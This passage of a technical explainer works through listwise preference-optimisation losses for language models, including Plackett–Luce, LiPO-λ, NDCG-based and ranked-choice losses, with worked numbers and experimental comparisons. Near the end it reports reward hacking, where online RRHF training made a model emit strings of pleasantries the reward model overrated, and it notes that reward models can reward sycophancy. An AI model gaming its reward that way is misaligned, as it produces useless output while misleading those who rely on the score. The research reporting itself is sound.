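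The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the true order, here $-\ln 0.209 = 1.57$. The first choice contributes 1.13 and the second contributes 0.44. In learning to rank, this loss is called *list MLE*, for maximum likelihood estimation.

A pairwise loss compares the same responses two at a time. The logistic loss on one pair is $\log\big(1 + e^{-(s_{\text{better}} - s_{\text{worse}})}\big)$, which gives 0.854 for A–B, 0.554 for A–C and 0.437 for B–C, a total of 1.85. The B–C loss equals the Plackett–Luce loss for the second choice, since only B and C are left by then. The totals differ because the pairwise loss compares A with B and C separately, for a combined loss of 1.41, while Plackett–Luce compares A with both at once, for a loss of 1.13.

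### PRO and listwise DPO

Two alignment methods from 2023 minimise this loss with different scores. The first, listwise DPO, uses implicit rewards as scores. Rafailov and colleagues derived it alongside the pairwise version but, as Liu and colleagues note, ran no experiments with it. As in the pairwise derivation, $Z(x)$ cancels because it scales the top and bottom of each fraction by the same factor.

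The other method, PRO, comes from *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2023). It starts with a loss that contrasts the best response with all the others at once. That loss ignores the order of the others, so PRO then drops the best response, contrasts the second with the rest, and repeats this down the list. The result is the Plackett–Luce formula. PRO scores each response by its average log-probability per token, as RRHF does, so it needs no reference model.

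PRO's ranking loss, which depends only on the gaps between scores, is 1.57 on the three responses from the RRHF example. RRHF's ranking loss was 0.3 and changed only the scores of A and B. PRO's loss also lowers C's score. It never reaches zero, however far apart the scores are, so PRO doesn't need a separate margin.

Like RRHF, PRO adds a fine-tuning loss on the best response. Song and colleagues set its weight to $0.05(l-1)^2$ for a list of $l$ responses, which is 0.05 for two responses and 2.45 for eight. Longer lists add more terms to the ranking loss, so a fixed weight would let the ranking loss dominate.

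### LiPO-λ

Plackett–Luce uses the order of the labels but not their values. Liu and colleagues wanted a loss that uses both, and adapted one called LambdaLoss, which search engineers had developed from 2006 onwards. LiPO-λ starts from the pairwise logistic losses and multiplies each one by a weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_\lambda = \sum_{\psi_i > \psi_j} \Delta_{ij}\, \log\big(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\big), \qquad \Delta_{ij} = |G_i - G_j| \cdot \left| \frac{1}{D(\tau_i)} - \frac{1}{D(\tau_j)} \right|$$

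The *gain* $G_i = 2^{\psi_i} - 1$ measures how good a response is. The *rank discount* $D(\tau_i) = \log_2(1 + \tau_i)$ depends on $\tau_i$, the response's rank under the policy's current scores. Dividing the gain by this discount leaves it unchanged in first place, but multiplies it by 0.631 in second and 0.5 in third. A pair therefore gets a large weight if its responses differ a lot in quality and one of them is near the top of the policy's ranking.

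In the example, B ranks first with a gain of 0.414, A second with 0.866, and C third with 0.072.

| Pair | Difference in gain | Difference in discount factor | Weight | Logistic loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.452 | 0.369 | 0.167 | 0.854 | 0.142 |
| A–C | 0.794 | 0.131 | 0.104 | 0.554 | 0.058 |
| B–C | 0.342 | 0.500 | 0.171 | 0.437 | 0.075 |

The weights raise the misordered pair A–B's share of the loss from 46% (0.854 of 1.846) to 52% (0.142 of 0.275). They lower A–C's share from 30% to 21%, because the policy ranks A and C next to each other near the bottom. B–C has the largest weight, even though its order is right, because the policy ranks B first and C last.

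The weights come from *discounted cumulative gain* (DCG), a standard measure of search quality that adds up each response's gain divided by its rank discount. Each pair's weight is the amount by which DCG would change if its two responses swapped places. For the policy's order, B, A, C, DCG is $0.414 + 0.866 \times 0.631 + 0.072 \times 0.5 = 0.997$. Swapping A and B gives the true order, which has a DCG of 1.163. The difference, 0.167, is the weight of the pair A–B.

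The weights also change during training. Once the model ranks A above B, the weight of A–C rises from 0.104 to 0.397, because A is now at the top and swapping it with C would make the ranking much worse. The weight of B–C drops to 0.045. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work on search which found that using the model's current ranking makes optimisation smoother than using the fixed places given by the labels.

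The three losses divide their effort differently. All of them raise A's score and lower the scores of B and C. If the upward push on A counts as 1, the downward pushes are:

| Loss | On B | On C |
|---|---|---|
| Plackett–Luce | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Sum of pairwise logistic losses | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| LiPO-λ | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Plackett–Luce barely lowers B, the response the policy overrates. The first choice, which favors A, pushes B down, but the second, which favors B over C, pushes it back up almost as hard. Relative to how much each loss raises A, LiPO-λ lowers B about twice as much as Plackett–Luce does. In a list of three with one mistake, LiPO-λ differs little from the plain sum of pairs.

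LiPO-λ is a weighted sum over pairs, so whether it counts as listwise is debatable. Zhao, Wang and Yin classed the underlying loss as pairwise in *Ordinal Preference Optimization* (2024), but as listwise in *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (2025). It fits the definition used here because the weight of each pair depends on how the other responses in the list rank.

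### What the order leaves out

Liu and colleagues illustrate the loss of information with two lists of labels, (0.99, 0.50, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.50, 0.49). The first list contains an excellent response, a mediocre one and a useless one, while the responses in the second are nearly equal in quality. Both lists have the same order, so Plackett–Luce gives them the same loss, 1.57 with the scores above, and the same influence on training. The LiPO-λ loss is 0.341 for the first list and 0.0067 for the second, about 50 times smaller. Prompts whose responses receive nearly equal labels from the scorer therefore have little influence on training.

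PRO has an optional version that also uses the sizes of the gaps between rewards. When a response wins a choice, this version multiplies each loser's score by the difference between its reward and the winner's, and multiplies the winner's score by the largest of those differences. If we take the example's labels as rewards and its original $p$ values as scores, the first choice in basic PRO pushes B down 1.8 times as hard as C, because the policy rates B higher. Including the reward gaps lowers the ratio to 1.2, so a larger share of the penalty goes to C, which is much worse than A. Liu and colleagues' complaint that PRO ignores label values applies only to its basic form.

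Using label values makes a method depend more on its scorer. In LiPO's main experiments, the policy wrote eight responses to each prompt, and an 11-billion-parameter pairwise reward model compared each response with every other. A response's label was its average probability of winning. If the reward model is overconfident, the labels spread out and the weights grow. When people, rather than a reward model, rank the responses, Liu and colleagues set each winning probability to 0 or 1. The labels for three responses are then 0.67, 0.33 and 0, whatever the true gaps in quality, so most of the benefit of using label values disappears.

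Ties are another problem for order-only losses. Plackett–Luce needs a complete order, so two equally good responses have to be put in an arbitrary order, which the policy then learns. LiPO-λ instead leaves out pairs with equal labels. Sometimes there is no right order. *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* (Blume, Uzkent et al., 2026) gives the example of a picture of an empty table with two wrong captions, neither clearly worse than the other. One mentions a bowl of fruit and the other a pitcher of water.

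They constructed lists whose order is certain. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a detailed description of a video, then add one visual error at a time while keeping the earlier ones, so each caption has one more error than the last. Listwise DPO can use this order directly, without a person or reward model ranking the captions. This works for factual descriptions, where errors can be counted, but it would be harder to apply to advice or humour.

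### Training on the ranking metric itself

LiPO-λ bases its weights on DCG. Two other methods are designed to maximise normalised DCG (NDCG) directly. NDCG divides DCG by its highest possible value, so a perfect order scores 1. The policy's order in the example scores $0.997/1.163 = 0.857$.

Zhao and colleagues argue that a low average pairwise loss does not guarantee a correct order. With two responses, a logistic loss below $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ means the better one scores higher. With three, the average loss can be below $\ln 2$ even when the order is wrong. For example, if the scores from best to worst response are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6, the average loss over the three pairs is 0.662, but the second and third are in the wrong order. Plackett–Luce has the same weakness. It gives those scores a loss of 1.75, lower than the 1.79 for three equal scores. NDCG, by contrast, reaches 1 only when the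 order is correct, provided the labels are all different.

Gradient descent can't optimize NDCG directly because NDCG depends on the order of the responses, not on how far apart their scores are. Raising A's score from 0.2 to 0.4 leaves the order unchanged, so NDCG stays at 0.857. Just past 0.5, the order changes and NDCG jumps to 1. The slope is zero everywhere except at such jumps.

One remedy is to replace each place with a smooth estimate. A response's place is one plus the number of responses that score higher, and a sigmoid can stand in for the yes-or-no question of which score is higher:

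$$\hat\tau_j = 1 + \sum_{i \neq j} \sigma\big(\alpha(s_i - s_j)\big)$$

With $\alpha = 5$, the estimated places of A, B and C are 2.00, 1.23 and 2.77 instead of 2, 1 and 3. The estimates change smoothly with the scores, and a larger $\alpha$ brings them closer to whole numbers. Zhao and colleagues tested this loss, called ApproxNDCG, but their main method, permutative preference alignment (PPA), smooths the sorting instead of the places.

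A sort can be written as a table of zeros and ones that says which response goes in which place. PPA uses a formula called NeuralSort to fill the table with fractions. For the example, with the smoothing temperature at 1, it gives:

| Place | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Second | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Third | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| Column total | 1.13 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

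First place now holds a blend of 49% B, 36% A and 15% C, and its gain is the weighted average of their gains, 0.53. PPA divides the blended gain in each place by that place's rank discount and adds up the results. Each row adds up to 1 but the columns do not, so A's gain would count 1.13 times instead of once. PPA corrects this by rescaling rows and columns in turn until every row and column adds up to 1. Models trained without this correction were much worse.

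At a temperature of 0.1, first place would be 95% B, which is much closer to a real sort. But Zhao and colleagues found that closer approximations of NDCG tended to produce worse models. A close approximation also has NDCG's flat stretches, where the gradient vanishes, and its sudden jumps. They also suggest that a strict order can lower the probability of good responses that the reward model scored only slightly below the best.

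*Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and Yu, 2024) sorts with a network of comparisons between neighbours. For three responses, the network compares the first and second places, then the second and third, then the first and second again. Each comparison swaps the neighbours partially, whereas an ordinary sort would swap them completely or leave them alone. If 0.2 is ahead of 0.5 and the steepness setting is 1, the swap is 79% complete and leaves values of 0.44 and 0.26. A partial swap keeps both the row and column totals at 1, so the method needs no correction afterwards.

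One listwise method scores each response by its average log-probability per token, without a reference model, and adds a term that depends on the response's place in the true ranking. This term requires each response to lead the next by a set margin and those further down by larger margins, much as in BRIO. The required lead also grows as the policy learns to separate responses by rank.

It is less clear why a language model should train on a discounted metric. In search, the discount reflects how people read from the top of the page, but a chatbot's user has no list of results to read. Zhou and colleagues argue that people's preferences also concentrate on the best responses, and they report that NDCG rose along with win rates as their models trained. That correlation is fairly weak evidence, because any two quantities that improve during training will tend to rise together. The shape of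 the discount seems to matter little. When they tried four versions, from a gentle $1/\sqrt{r}$ to a steep $1/r^2$ for place $r$, the win rates ranged from 40.4% to 43.4%, with error margins of four to five points.

PPA also performed about as well when the gain was $\psi$ instead of $2^\psi - 1$. Zhao and colleagues concluded that what matters is for the gain to have the right order, but that conclusion is too strong, because the two formulas give almost the same values between 0 and 1 and both use the label values. Replacing the labels with evenly spaced ranks would have tested the claim properly.

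### Ranked choice models

Plackett–Luce is one theory of how people choose. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) takes others from economics and marketing, where researchers have long predicted which product a shopper will pick. Its framework, ranked choice preference optimization (RCPO), treats the candidate responses as the products. Any choice model that turns rewards into probabilities can supply a loss, as long as its gradient is simple enough to compute. Training replaces the reward with DPO's implicit reward and maximises the probability of the choices in the data.

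A large class of models assumes that a person adds random noise to the value of each option and picks the highest total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, this gives the *multinomial logit* model, in which the probability of picking a response with value $s$ is proportional to $e^{s}$. Repeating the choice among the remaining responses gives the Plackett–Luce model. RCPO can stop after the first few choices, which suits annotators who name only the best response or the top few. If an annotator says only that A is the best of the three, the loss is the first part of the Plackett–Luce loss, 1.13.

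Tang and Feng's other main example, *Mallows-RMJ*, uses only the order of the responses. It assumes a central ranking and makes each choice less likely the further down that ranking it lies. If $d$ of the $n$ responses on offer rank above a response, the probability of picking it is

$$\frac{\phi^{d}}{1 + \phi + \dots + \phi^{\,n-1}}$$

where $\phi$ is between 0 and 1. With $\phi = 0.5$ and three responses, the probabilities are 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14, whether the responses are far apart in quality or nearly equal. The odds between two responses depend on what lies between them. They are 2 to 1 for neighbours, and 4 to 1 if there is one response in between. In the multinomial logit model, the other options have no effect on those odds.

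When a person picks a best response, the Mallows-RMJ loss is $-\log \phi$ times the number of responses that the policy scores above that one. That count changes in jumps, so training replaces each comparison with a sigmoid. The parameter $\phi$ can differ between prompts, and estimating it from entropy gives more weight to prompts where preferences are more consistent.

For a longer ranking, the loss compares neighbours and weights the top of the list more heavily. In the example, it is $-\log \phi$ times

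$$2\,\sigma(s_B - s_A) + \sigma(s_C - s_B) = 1.149 + 0.354$$

The misordered pair A–B now makes up 76% of the loss, compared with 52% under LiPO-λ. The loss never compares A with C directly.

Tang and Feng see ignoring the size of the gaps as an advantage because it may protect training from noisy feedback, whereas Liu and colleagues had called it a loss of information. The sigmoid could provide this protection by giving little weight to pairs where the policy strongly disagrees with the label. Suppose the policy scores the supposedly worse response 5 points higher. The logistic loss is about 5, and its gradient is at 99% of its maximum size. The sigmoid loss is close to its upper limit of 1, where it is almost flat, so its gradient is only about 0.007, compared with 0.25 for two equal scores. This helps if the label is wrong, but if the label is right, training will hardly correct the policy's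 mistake. The sigmoid loss therefore works best when the policy starts out roughly right and the labels contain errors.

### Ranked f-divergence optimisation

Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, use the rankings to build two distributions of responses rather than to model choices. The aligned distribution contains mostly high-ranked responses, and the unaligned one mostly low-ranked responses. Training adjusts the policy so that its implicit rewards distinguish the two distributions. Each choice of *f-divergence*, a measure of how far apart two distributions are (KL divergence is one example), gives a different loss in a family called f-RPO.

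A response at place $i$ in a list of $k$ enters the aligned distribution with a weight proportional to $k - i$. Each time it does, the responses below it enter the unaligned distribution, with more weight the further down they are. For three responses, the weights are:

| Response | Aligned | Unaligned | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.667 | 0 | +0.667 |
| B | 0.333 | 0.222 | +0.111 |
| C | 0 | 0.778 | −0.778 |

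With *total variation*, a divergence based on the absolute difference in probabilities, the loss for this list simplifies to

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big(0.667\,\sigma(s_A) + 0.111\,\sigma(s_B) - 0.778\,\sigma(s_C)\big)$$

which is −0.033 for the example scores. No term compares one response with another. Each response moves according to its own rank and score, and B's score goes up slightly even though the policy already overrates it. The order improves only because A rises faster. For lists of two, total variation gives the same kind of loss as KTO, a method for single responses marked good or bad.

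Haldar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and weights like these, the best possible policy never gives a worse response a higher implicit reward than a better one. The theorem allows ties, and total variation does not rule them out. The loss above is lowest when A and B both have very high rewards and C has a very low one, so minimizing it does not require A to beat B. The version based on reverse KL divergence, which swaps the roles of the two distributions, separates A from B. At its minimum for this list, B's reward settles at $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$ while A's keeps growing. Despite its looser guarantee, total variation produced the higher win rate on three of the four models they tested.

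As with DPO, the implicit rewards can rank the responses correctly while the policy's probabilities rank them incorrectly. Haldar and colleagues work out how small $\beta$ must be to prevent this. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of the better response over the worse one by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between their implicit rewards. If the worse response is ten times as likely under the reference model and $\Delta$ is 0.5, the better response becomes more likely only if $\beta$ is below about 0.22.

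## Do longer rankings give better models, and who supplies them?

In *LiPO*, the broadest test of ranking losses on language models, Liu and colleagues trained the same model on the same ranked lists with seven different losses. Their own listwise method won, but the margin depended heavily on who judged the results.

### Seven losses on the same lists

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned T5-large, a model with 770 million parameters, for two tasks: summarising Reddit posts and continuing the conversations in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. The fine-tuned model then generated eight responses to each prompt, and the pairwise reward model labelled them. The pairwise losses used every pair in a list, so they covered the same responses as the listwise losses.

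The comparison included some losses simpler than DPO. A *pointwise* loss fits each response's score to its own label without comparing responses. The softmax loss turns the labels into shares of a total and trains the scores to reproduce those shares. The table shows the trained model's win rate (%) against the dataset's reference response, according to the reward model and according to PaLM 2, a large Google model.

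| Loss | Reddit, reward model | Reddit, PaLM 2 | Dialogue, reward model | Dialogue, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, squared error | 49.4 | 39.9 | 57.6 | 22.0 |
| Pointwise, cross-entropy | 64.1 | 49.3 | 71.4 | 25.7 |
| Softmax | 75.4 | 58.6 | 73.2 | 28.9 |
| Pairwise hinge (SLiC) | 87.2 | 67.2 | 89.7 | 42.1 |
| Pairwise logistic (DPO on all pairs) | 88.5 | 67.1 | 91.1 | 44.8 |
| Plackett–Luce (listwise DPO) | 88.3 | 67.1 | 90.6 | 43.3 |
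| LiPO-λ | 90.6 | 68.3 | 92.6 | 47.9 |

The pointwise losses did badly. Squared error probably did so because the labels are all positive, so it starts by making every response more likely, even one with a label of 0.1. Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05, so a score that matches that label means the policy is $e^{2} \approx 7$ times as likely as the reference model to write the response. Cross-entropy makes responses with labels below 0.5 less likely.

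Only one listwise method, LiPO-λ, did better than ordinary DPO on all the pairs. Listwise DPO did no better than ordinary DPO, and softmax did much worse.

The reward model's win rates should be discounted because the same model labeled the training lists and selected which checkpoint to keep from each run. PaLM 2, the other judge, had no part in the training. On dialogue, LiPO-λ beat the reference response 92.6% of the time according to the reward model, but 47.9% according to PaLM 2. That 45-point gap is far larger than any gap among the best four losses. LiPO-λ still came first with PaLM 2 as judge, leading DPO by 3.1 points on dialogue but only 1.2 points on Reddit, where the 95% confidence intervals overlap.

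Liu and colleagues also asked crowd workers to compare the outputs of DPO, listwise DPO and LiPO-λ, with three people judging each item. On Reddit, the workers chose LiPO-λ's summary in 40% of cases, DPO's in 19% and listwise DPO's in 16%. The average quality ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, were closer, at 3.80 for LiPO-λ, 3.63 for DPO and 3.67 for listwise DPO. On dialogue, the workers chose LiPO-λ in 27% of cases and each of the other two in 20%. When the Reddit test was repeated with an 11-billion-parameter policy, LiPO-λ lost most of its lead over DPO. Workers chose LiPO-λ in 27% of cases, DPO in 25% and listwise DPO in 19%.

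Another experiment used human rankings from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations. The models were trained on the 2,600 English training prompts that had exactly three ranked responses. Judged by PaLM 2, LiPO-λ beat the reference response 27.1% of the time, compared with 25.5% for DPO and 23.5% for listwise DPO. But the test set had only 155 prompts, so the lead over DPO amounts to two and a half prompts, with a tie counting as half. That is too small to support any conclusion.

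### How long should the list be?

On the Reddit task, most losses did better with longer lists than with pairs, but only LiPO-λ kept improving as the lists grew. Using Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model, Zhao and colleagues also found that lists clearly beat pairs, and many losses did best with eight responses.

In *GroupDPO*, Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) tested up to 16 responses per prompt with a newer model, Olmo 3 7B. Results improved from two responses to eight and then levelled off. They used a reward model to pick the best and worst responses to each prompt, then discarded the scores, which left a good group and a bad group with no order within either. So at least part of the benefit of longer lists does not come from the ranking.

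Their explanation is that averaging the gradient over all good–bad pairs removes the noise that comes from picking one pair at random. Eight good and eight bad responses make 64 such pairs. The gradient from one random pair is right on average, but it varies with the pair chosen.

In these experiments, longer lists also meant more text to generate, label and train on. Using four times as many prompts with two responses each might have worked as well as using eight responses per prompt.

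Long lists also use a lot of memory. In a listwise loss, the push on each response depends on the scores of the others, so a straightforward implementation has to hold the intermediate results for the whole list at once. Leng and colleagues avoid this by running the policy twice. The first pass only computes the scores, which determine how hard the loss pushes each response up or down. In the earlier worked example, the Plackett–Luce loss pushes A up with a weight of 0.68 and pushes B and C down with weights of 0.08 and 0.59. The second pass keeps these weights fixed and trains on one response at a time. The gradient is the same, and memory use hardly grows with the length of the list. Training on the pairs one by one would also save memory, but 64 pairs would require processing 128 responses instead of 16.

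### Does the advantage over pairwise training persist?

Longer rankings mostly give better models than a single pair per prompt, but they have little advantage over many pairs drawn from the same responses. Zhao and colleagues tested both comparisons on Mistral-7B, using lists of eight responses. The losses they tested included their own, ordinal preference optimization (OPO), which smooths the sorting in NDCG in the same way as PPA. GPT-4 Turbo compared each trained model's answers with those of the starting model, and the table gives the win rates in per cent.

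| What the loss used | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Best response against worst | 74.8 | 52.2 |
| Best against each of the others | 86.7 | 63.4 |
| All pairs | 82.8 | 61.6 |
| Plackett–Luce | 83.5 | 66.6 |
| LiPO-λ | 86.1 | 69.1 |
| OPO (smoothed NDCG) | 87.5 | 67.8 |

Comparing the best response with each of the other seven, instead of only with the worst, gained 12 points on AlpacaEval. That scheme is pairwise and ignores the order of the other seven. OPO, which uses the whole ranking, scored less than one point higher, which is well within the noise for a test of 805 prompts. The listwise losses have a clearer lead on MT-Bench, but that benchmark has only 80 questions.

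Leng and colleagues' results on newer models point the same way. These are averages over benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and instruction-following:

| Training | Gemma 3 4B | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3.1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 39.0 | 47.3 |
| DPO, one random good–bad pair | 32.8 | 48.5 | 56.5 |
| DPO, best against worst | 31.7 | 50.5 | 58.4 |
| All good–bad pairs | 31.8 | 52.0 | 59.6 |
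| Three other group losses | 32.0–32.8 | 50.9–51.7 | 57.5–58.8 |

The paper concludes that groups of responses consistently beat single pairs. This holds for the two Olmo models when the single pair is random. But developers usually pair the best response with the worst, and against that baseline the best group loss leads by only 1.2 to 1.5 points. One group loss does worse than the baseline on the largest model, and Gemma gained nothing from groups.

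*Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) reports larger gains for a listwise loss over DPO. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 58.4% to 63.3% for one model and from 36.8% to 40.0% for another. But DPO learned from only two sampled responses at a time, so the gains probably come from the extra responses as well as the listwise loss.

Haldar and colleagues trained models with pairwise and listwise DPO for the same number of steps. They measured how well each model ordered five responses using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for a perfect order and about 0 for a random one. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 0.03 before training, 0.100 after pairwise DPO, 0.113 after listwise DPO and 0.165 after the reverse-KL version of f-RPO. Pairwise training was at a disadvantage because five responses make ten pairs, and it probably covered fewer of these comparisons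 in the same number of steps. The measure does not assess the quality of the answers a model writes.

They judged written answers separately, for the listwise losses only, and found big differences between them. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, listwise DPO beat the untrained model 56.5% of the time, and total-variation f-RPO beat it 81.2% of the time. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model the figures were 48.6% and 55.3%, so listwise DPO left that model no better than before. These results are hard to reconcile with Leng and colleagues' finding that the choice of group loss hardly mattered. Leng and colleagues added an imitation term on the good responses to every loss, which may have evened out the differences.

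### People, reward models and AI judges

People are the most expensive rankers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that ranking five responses is faster than labeling all ten pairs separately. Someone who sorts five responses by comparing two at a time needs at most seven comparisons, and eight responses need at most 16 instead of 28. If Lambert's budget range for preference data, $100,000 to $1 million, were spread over 33,000 prompts, the number OpenAI used for InstructGPT's reward model, the cost would be roughly $3 to $30 a prompt.

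People are also less likely to agree on longer rankings. Two people give five responses the same order only if they agree on all four adjacent pairs. If they agreed on each pair independently at the 72.6% rate of OpenAI's contractors, their full rankings would match about 28% of the time. Ties are also common, and Plackett–Luce has to order them arbitrarily. In Liu and colleagues' human evaluation, a quarter of the Reddit items and a third of the dialogue items had no single favorite.

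A reward model is cheaper and can label millions of responses, but it learned from human comparisons and is about as fallible as the people who made them. Liu and colleagues' reward model predicted held-out human choices 73.2% of the time on summaries and 69.8% on dialogue. It reads two responses at once, so the number of evaluations grows with the square of the list length. The reward model in RRHF scores each response alone, so a list of eight takes eight evaluations. Haldar and colleagues discarded lists in which neighbouring responses had similar scores. This gives cleaner labels, but their results exclude the prompts where ranking is hardest.

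A general-purpose language model can rank responses without further training, as ChatGPT did for Wombat. Its verdict may depend on which response it reads first. When Liu and colleagues used PaLM 2 as a judge, they sampled eight verdicts on each pair, four of them with the responses in reverse order. A list of eight responses contains 28 pairs, so labeling it this way would take 224 verdicts. Rankings can also be incomplete. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to rankings from three language models, and one of them, GPT-OSS, left out a candidate on two prompts. The reward is a weighted sum of scores on a written rubric, so anyone can see which criteria drive it. The paper also warns that agreement with other reward models does not prove quality, because models trained on preference data can reward sycophancy, meaning flattery and undue agreement with the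 user.

Most of the experiments on ranked responses relied on a learned scorer:

| Experiment | Ranker |
|---|---|
| RRHF, main experiments | Public reward model trained on human pairs |
| Wombat | ChatGPT |
| LiPO, Reddit and dialogue | Reward model trained on human pairs |
| LiPO, OpenAssistant | People |
| OPO | ArmoRM, a public reward model |
| GroupDPO, general tasks | Skywork-Reward-V2, a public reward model |
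| GroupDPO, mathematics | Program that checks the final answer |
| f-RPO | Skywork-Reward-V2 |

RRHF and LiPO therefore still use a reward model, but only to label responses before the policy is trained, so developers can inspect or filter the labels first. The policy still learns from the reward model's mistakes, though, and somebody still has to collect human comparisons to train the reward model. DPO on human-labeled pairs needs no reward model at any stage.

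When a program can check answers, nobody has to train a scorer. Leng and colleagues had Qwen3 4B write answers to mathematics problems during training and sorted them into right and wrong. Models trained with the group losses averaged 46.6% to 47.6% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.7% for DPO on single pairs.

### What a single ranking hides

A reward model usually ranks the responses to a prompt the same way for every user. Suppose half of a chatbot's users rank a short response first, a medium one second and a long one third, and the other half rank them in the reverse order. The best-fitting Plackett–Luce model gives the medium response the highest score and predicts that 41% of users would rank it first, although none do. It gives each of the two real orders a probability of 0.172, barely above the 0.167 of a random guess.

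A *mixture of Plackett–Luce models* allows for several groups of people, each with its own scores. The probability of a ranking is

$$P(\text{ranking}) = \sum_{c=1}^{k} \alpha_c\, P_c(\text{ranking})$$

where $\alpha_c$ is the share of people in group $c$ and $P_c$ is that group's Plackett–Luce model. With two equal groups, the mixture can give each of the real orders a probability close to 0.5.

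Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, fit such a mixture without knowing who belongs to which group. They alternate between estimating which group each ranking came from and retraining each group's model with more weight on the rankings that probably belong to it. If two equally large groups give a ranking probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, the ranking counts 75% towards the first group and 25% towards the second.

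Short rankings may not contain enough information to separate groups of people with different preferences. For example, half of one population might rank four responses A, B, C, D and the other half B, A, D, C, so people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D. In a second population, half might rank them A, B, D, C and the other half B, A, C, D, so people who prefer A to B instead prefer D to C. Rankings of any two or three of these responses look the same in both populations, and only rankings of all four reveal the difference. In general, rankings of $2k-1$ or fewer responses cannot reliably separate $k$ groups, so four groups need at least eight responses. This is a reason to want longer rankings even if they don't directly produce a better policy, although several short rankings from the same known person could also show which preferences go together.

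Li and colleagues lengthen short rankings by adding responses from an untuned model and placing them, unordered, at the bottom. They tested this on UltraFeedback, a dataset with separate ratings for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness, and treated each criterion as a group. Their method assigned 70.9% of rankings to the right criterion, compared with about 27% for mixtures of pairwise models and 25% expected by chance. It also correctly predicted the order of 75.0% of pairs, which fell to 71.6% when the same rankings were broken into pairs for the method. A single LiPO model predicted 63.3% correctly, and DPO 58.2%. This test used criteria rather than people as groups, and its prompts were selected because the criteria disagreed on them. In a second test, with 12 demographic profiles as the groups, the method identified the right profile 57.1% of the time, compared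 with less than 20% for the pairwise mixtures.

Finding the groups doesn't determine which response to give a new user whose group is unknown. If 60% of people prefer response A and 40% prefer B, RLHF tends to produce A almost every time, so drawing more samples doesn't help the people who prefer B. Cai and Zheng (2026) prove in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* that when a model offers $k$ responses and lets the user choose, the highest win rate it can guarantee against any model that offers one response is $k/(k+1)$. This is 50% for one response, 67% for two and 80% for four. The result also holds when preferences follow a mixture of Plackett–Luce models.

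Reaching it requires a policy whose responses stay varied. A policy that writes A and B equally often will include both in four samples 87.5% of the time. Cai and Zheng also construct cases in which a policy trained to maximize its win rate with one response can guarantee a win rate of little more than 50%, however many responses it offers, because its samples are nearly identical.

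## Is training on rankings stable, and can the model game the scorer?

Stability can mean three separate things: that results hardly depend on a method's settings, that the policy doesn't drift towards worse responses as training continues, or that wrong labels do little harm. Yuan and colleagues presented RRHF as easy to tune. It converged with the same settings as ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and the reward rose as the loss fell, so a developer could follow progress from the loss alone. But the responses were fixed before training, and the reward model that ranked them also graded the results, so these findings don't show whether RRHF avoids drift or tolerates wrong labels.

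DPO seems to need more tuning. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024) compared DPO, a version of DPO that divides by response length, and SimPO across many combinations of settings. Many of the DPO runs failed to improve on the fine-tuned model they started from.

### RRHF with online sampling

Yuan and colleagues also tried RRHF with responses sampled during training. They updated the sampling model every 32 steps and scored each new batch with the reward model. The average reward rose from about −1.0 to 0.34. Perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to another language model (here GPT-2), rose from about 15 to 63.8. At that level, GPT-2 was on average as uncertain about the next token as if it had about 64 equally likely candidates.

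The trained model had stopped answering questions and instead wrote strings of pleasantries such as "That sounds great! I appreciate your help. Thanks for your help!" The reward model's score is a *proxy* for people's judgement, and raising a proxy without improving what it stands for is *reward hacking*. Yuan and colleagues found the problem by reading the responses. Perplexity alone would not have exposed it, because LLaMA trained with ordinary offline RRHF had a perplexity of 67.1.

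Subtracting a KL penalty from the reward, with a coefficient of 0.01, lowered perplexity to 19.8. The reward fell to −0.86, still better than the −1.03 that both PPO and offline RRHF scored. However, the penalty needs a reference model, which RRHF was meant to avoid, and its coefficient needs tuning. Training then keeps three models in memory (the policy, the reference model and the reward model that scores new samples), only one fewer than PPO. Online training also took about 30 hours instead of four to six. The human evaluation did not include this version, so the only evidence that it beat offline RRHF comes from the reward model it was trained against.

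A fixed set of responses limits this kind of gaming because a reply that the reward model overrates can affect training only if it is already in the set. With online sampling, each update makes high-scoring replies and variations on them more common in the next batch, so training becomes a search for replies the reward model overrates. The same search can find answers better than any in the original set, so fixing the responses also limits improvement.

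Training can also fall between offline and online. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) varies the number of training steps $s$ between updates of the sampling model. Training is fully online at $s = 1$ and approaches offline training as $s$ grows. The RRHF test updated the sampling model every 32 steps ($s = 32$), which was still frequent enough for the policy to exploit the reward model.

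### Over-optimisation in DPO-style losses

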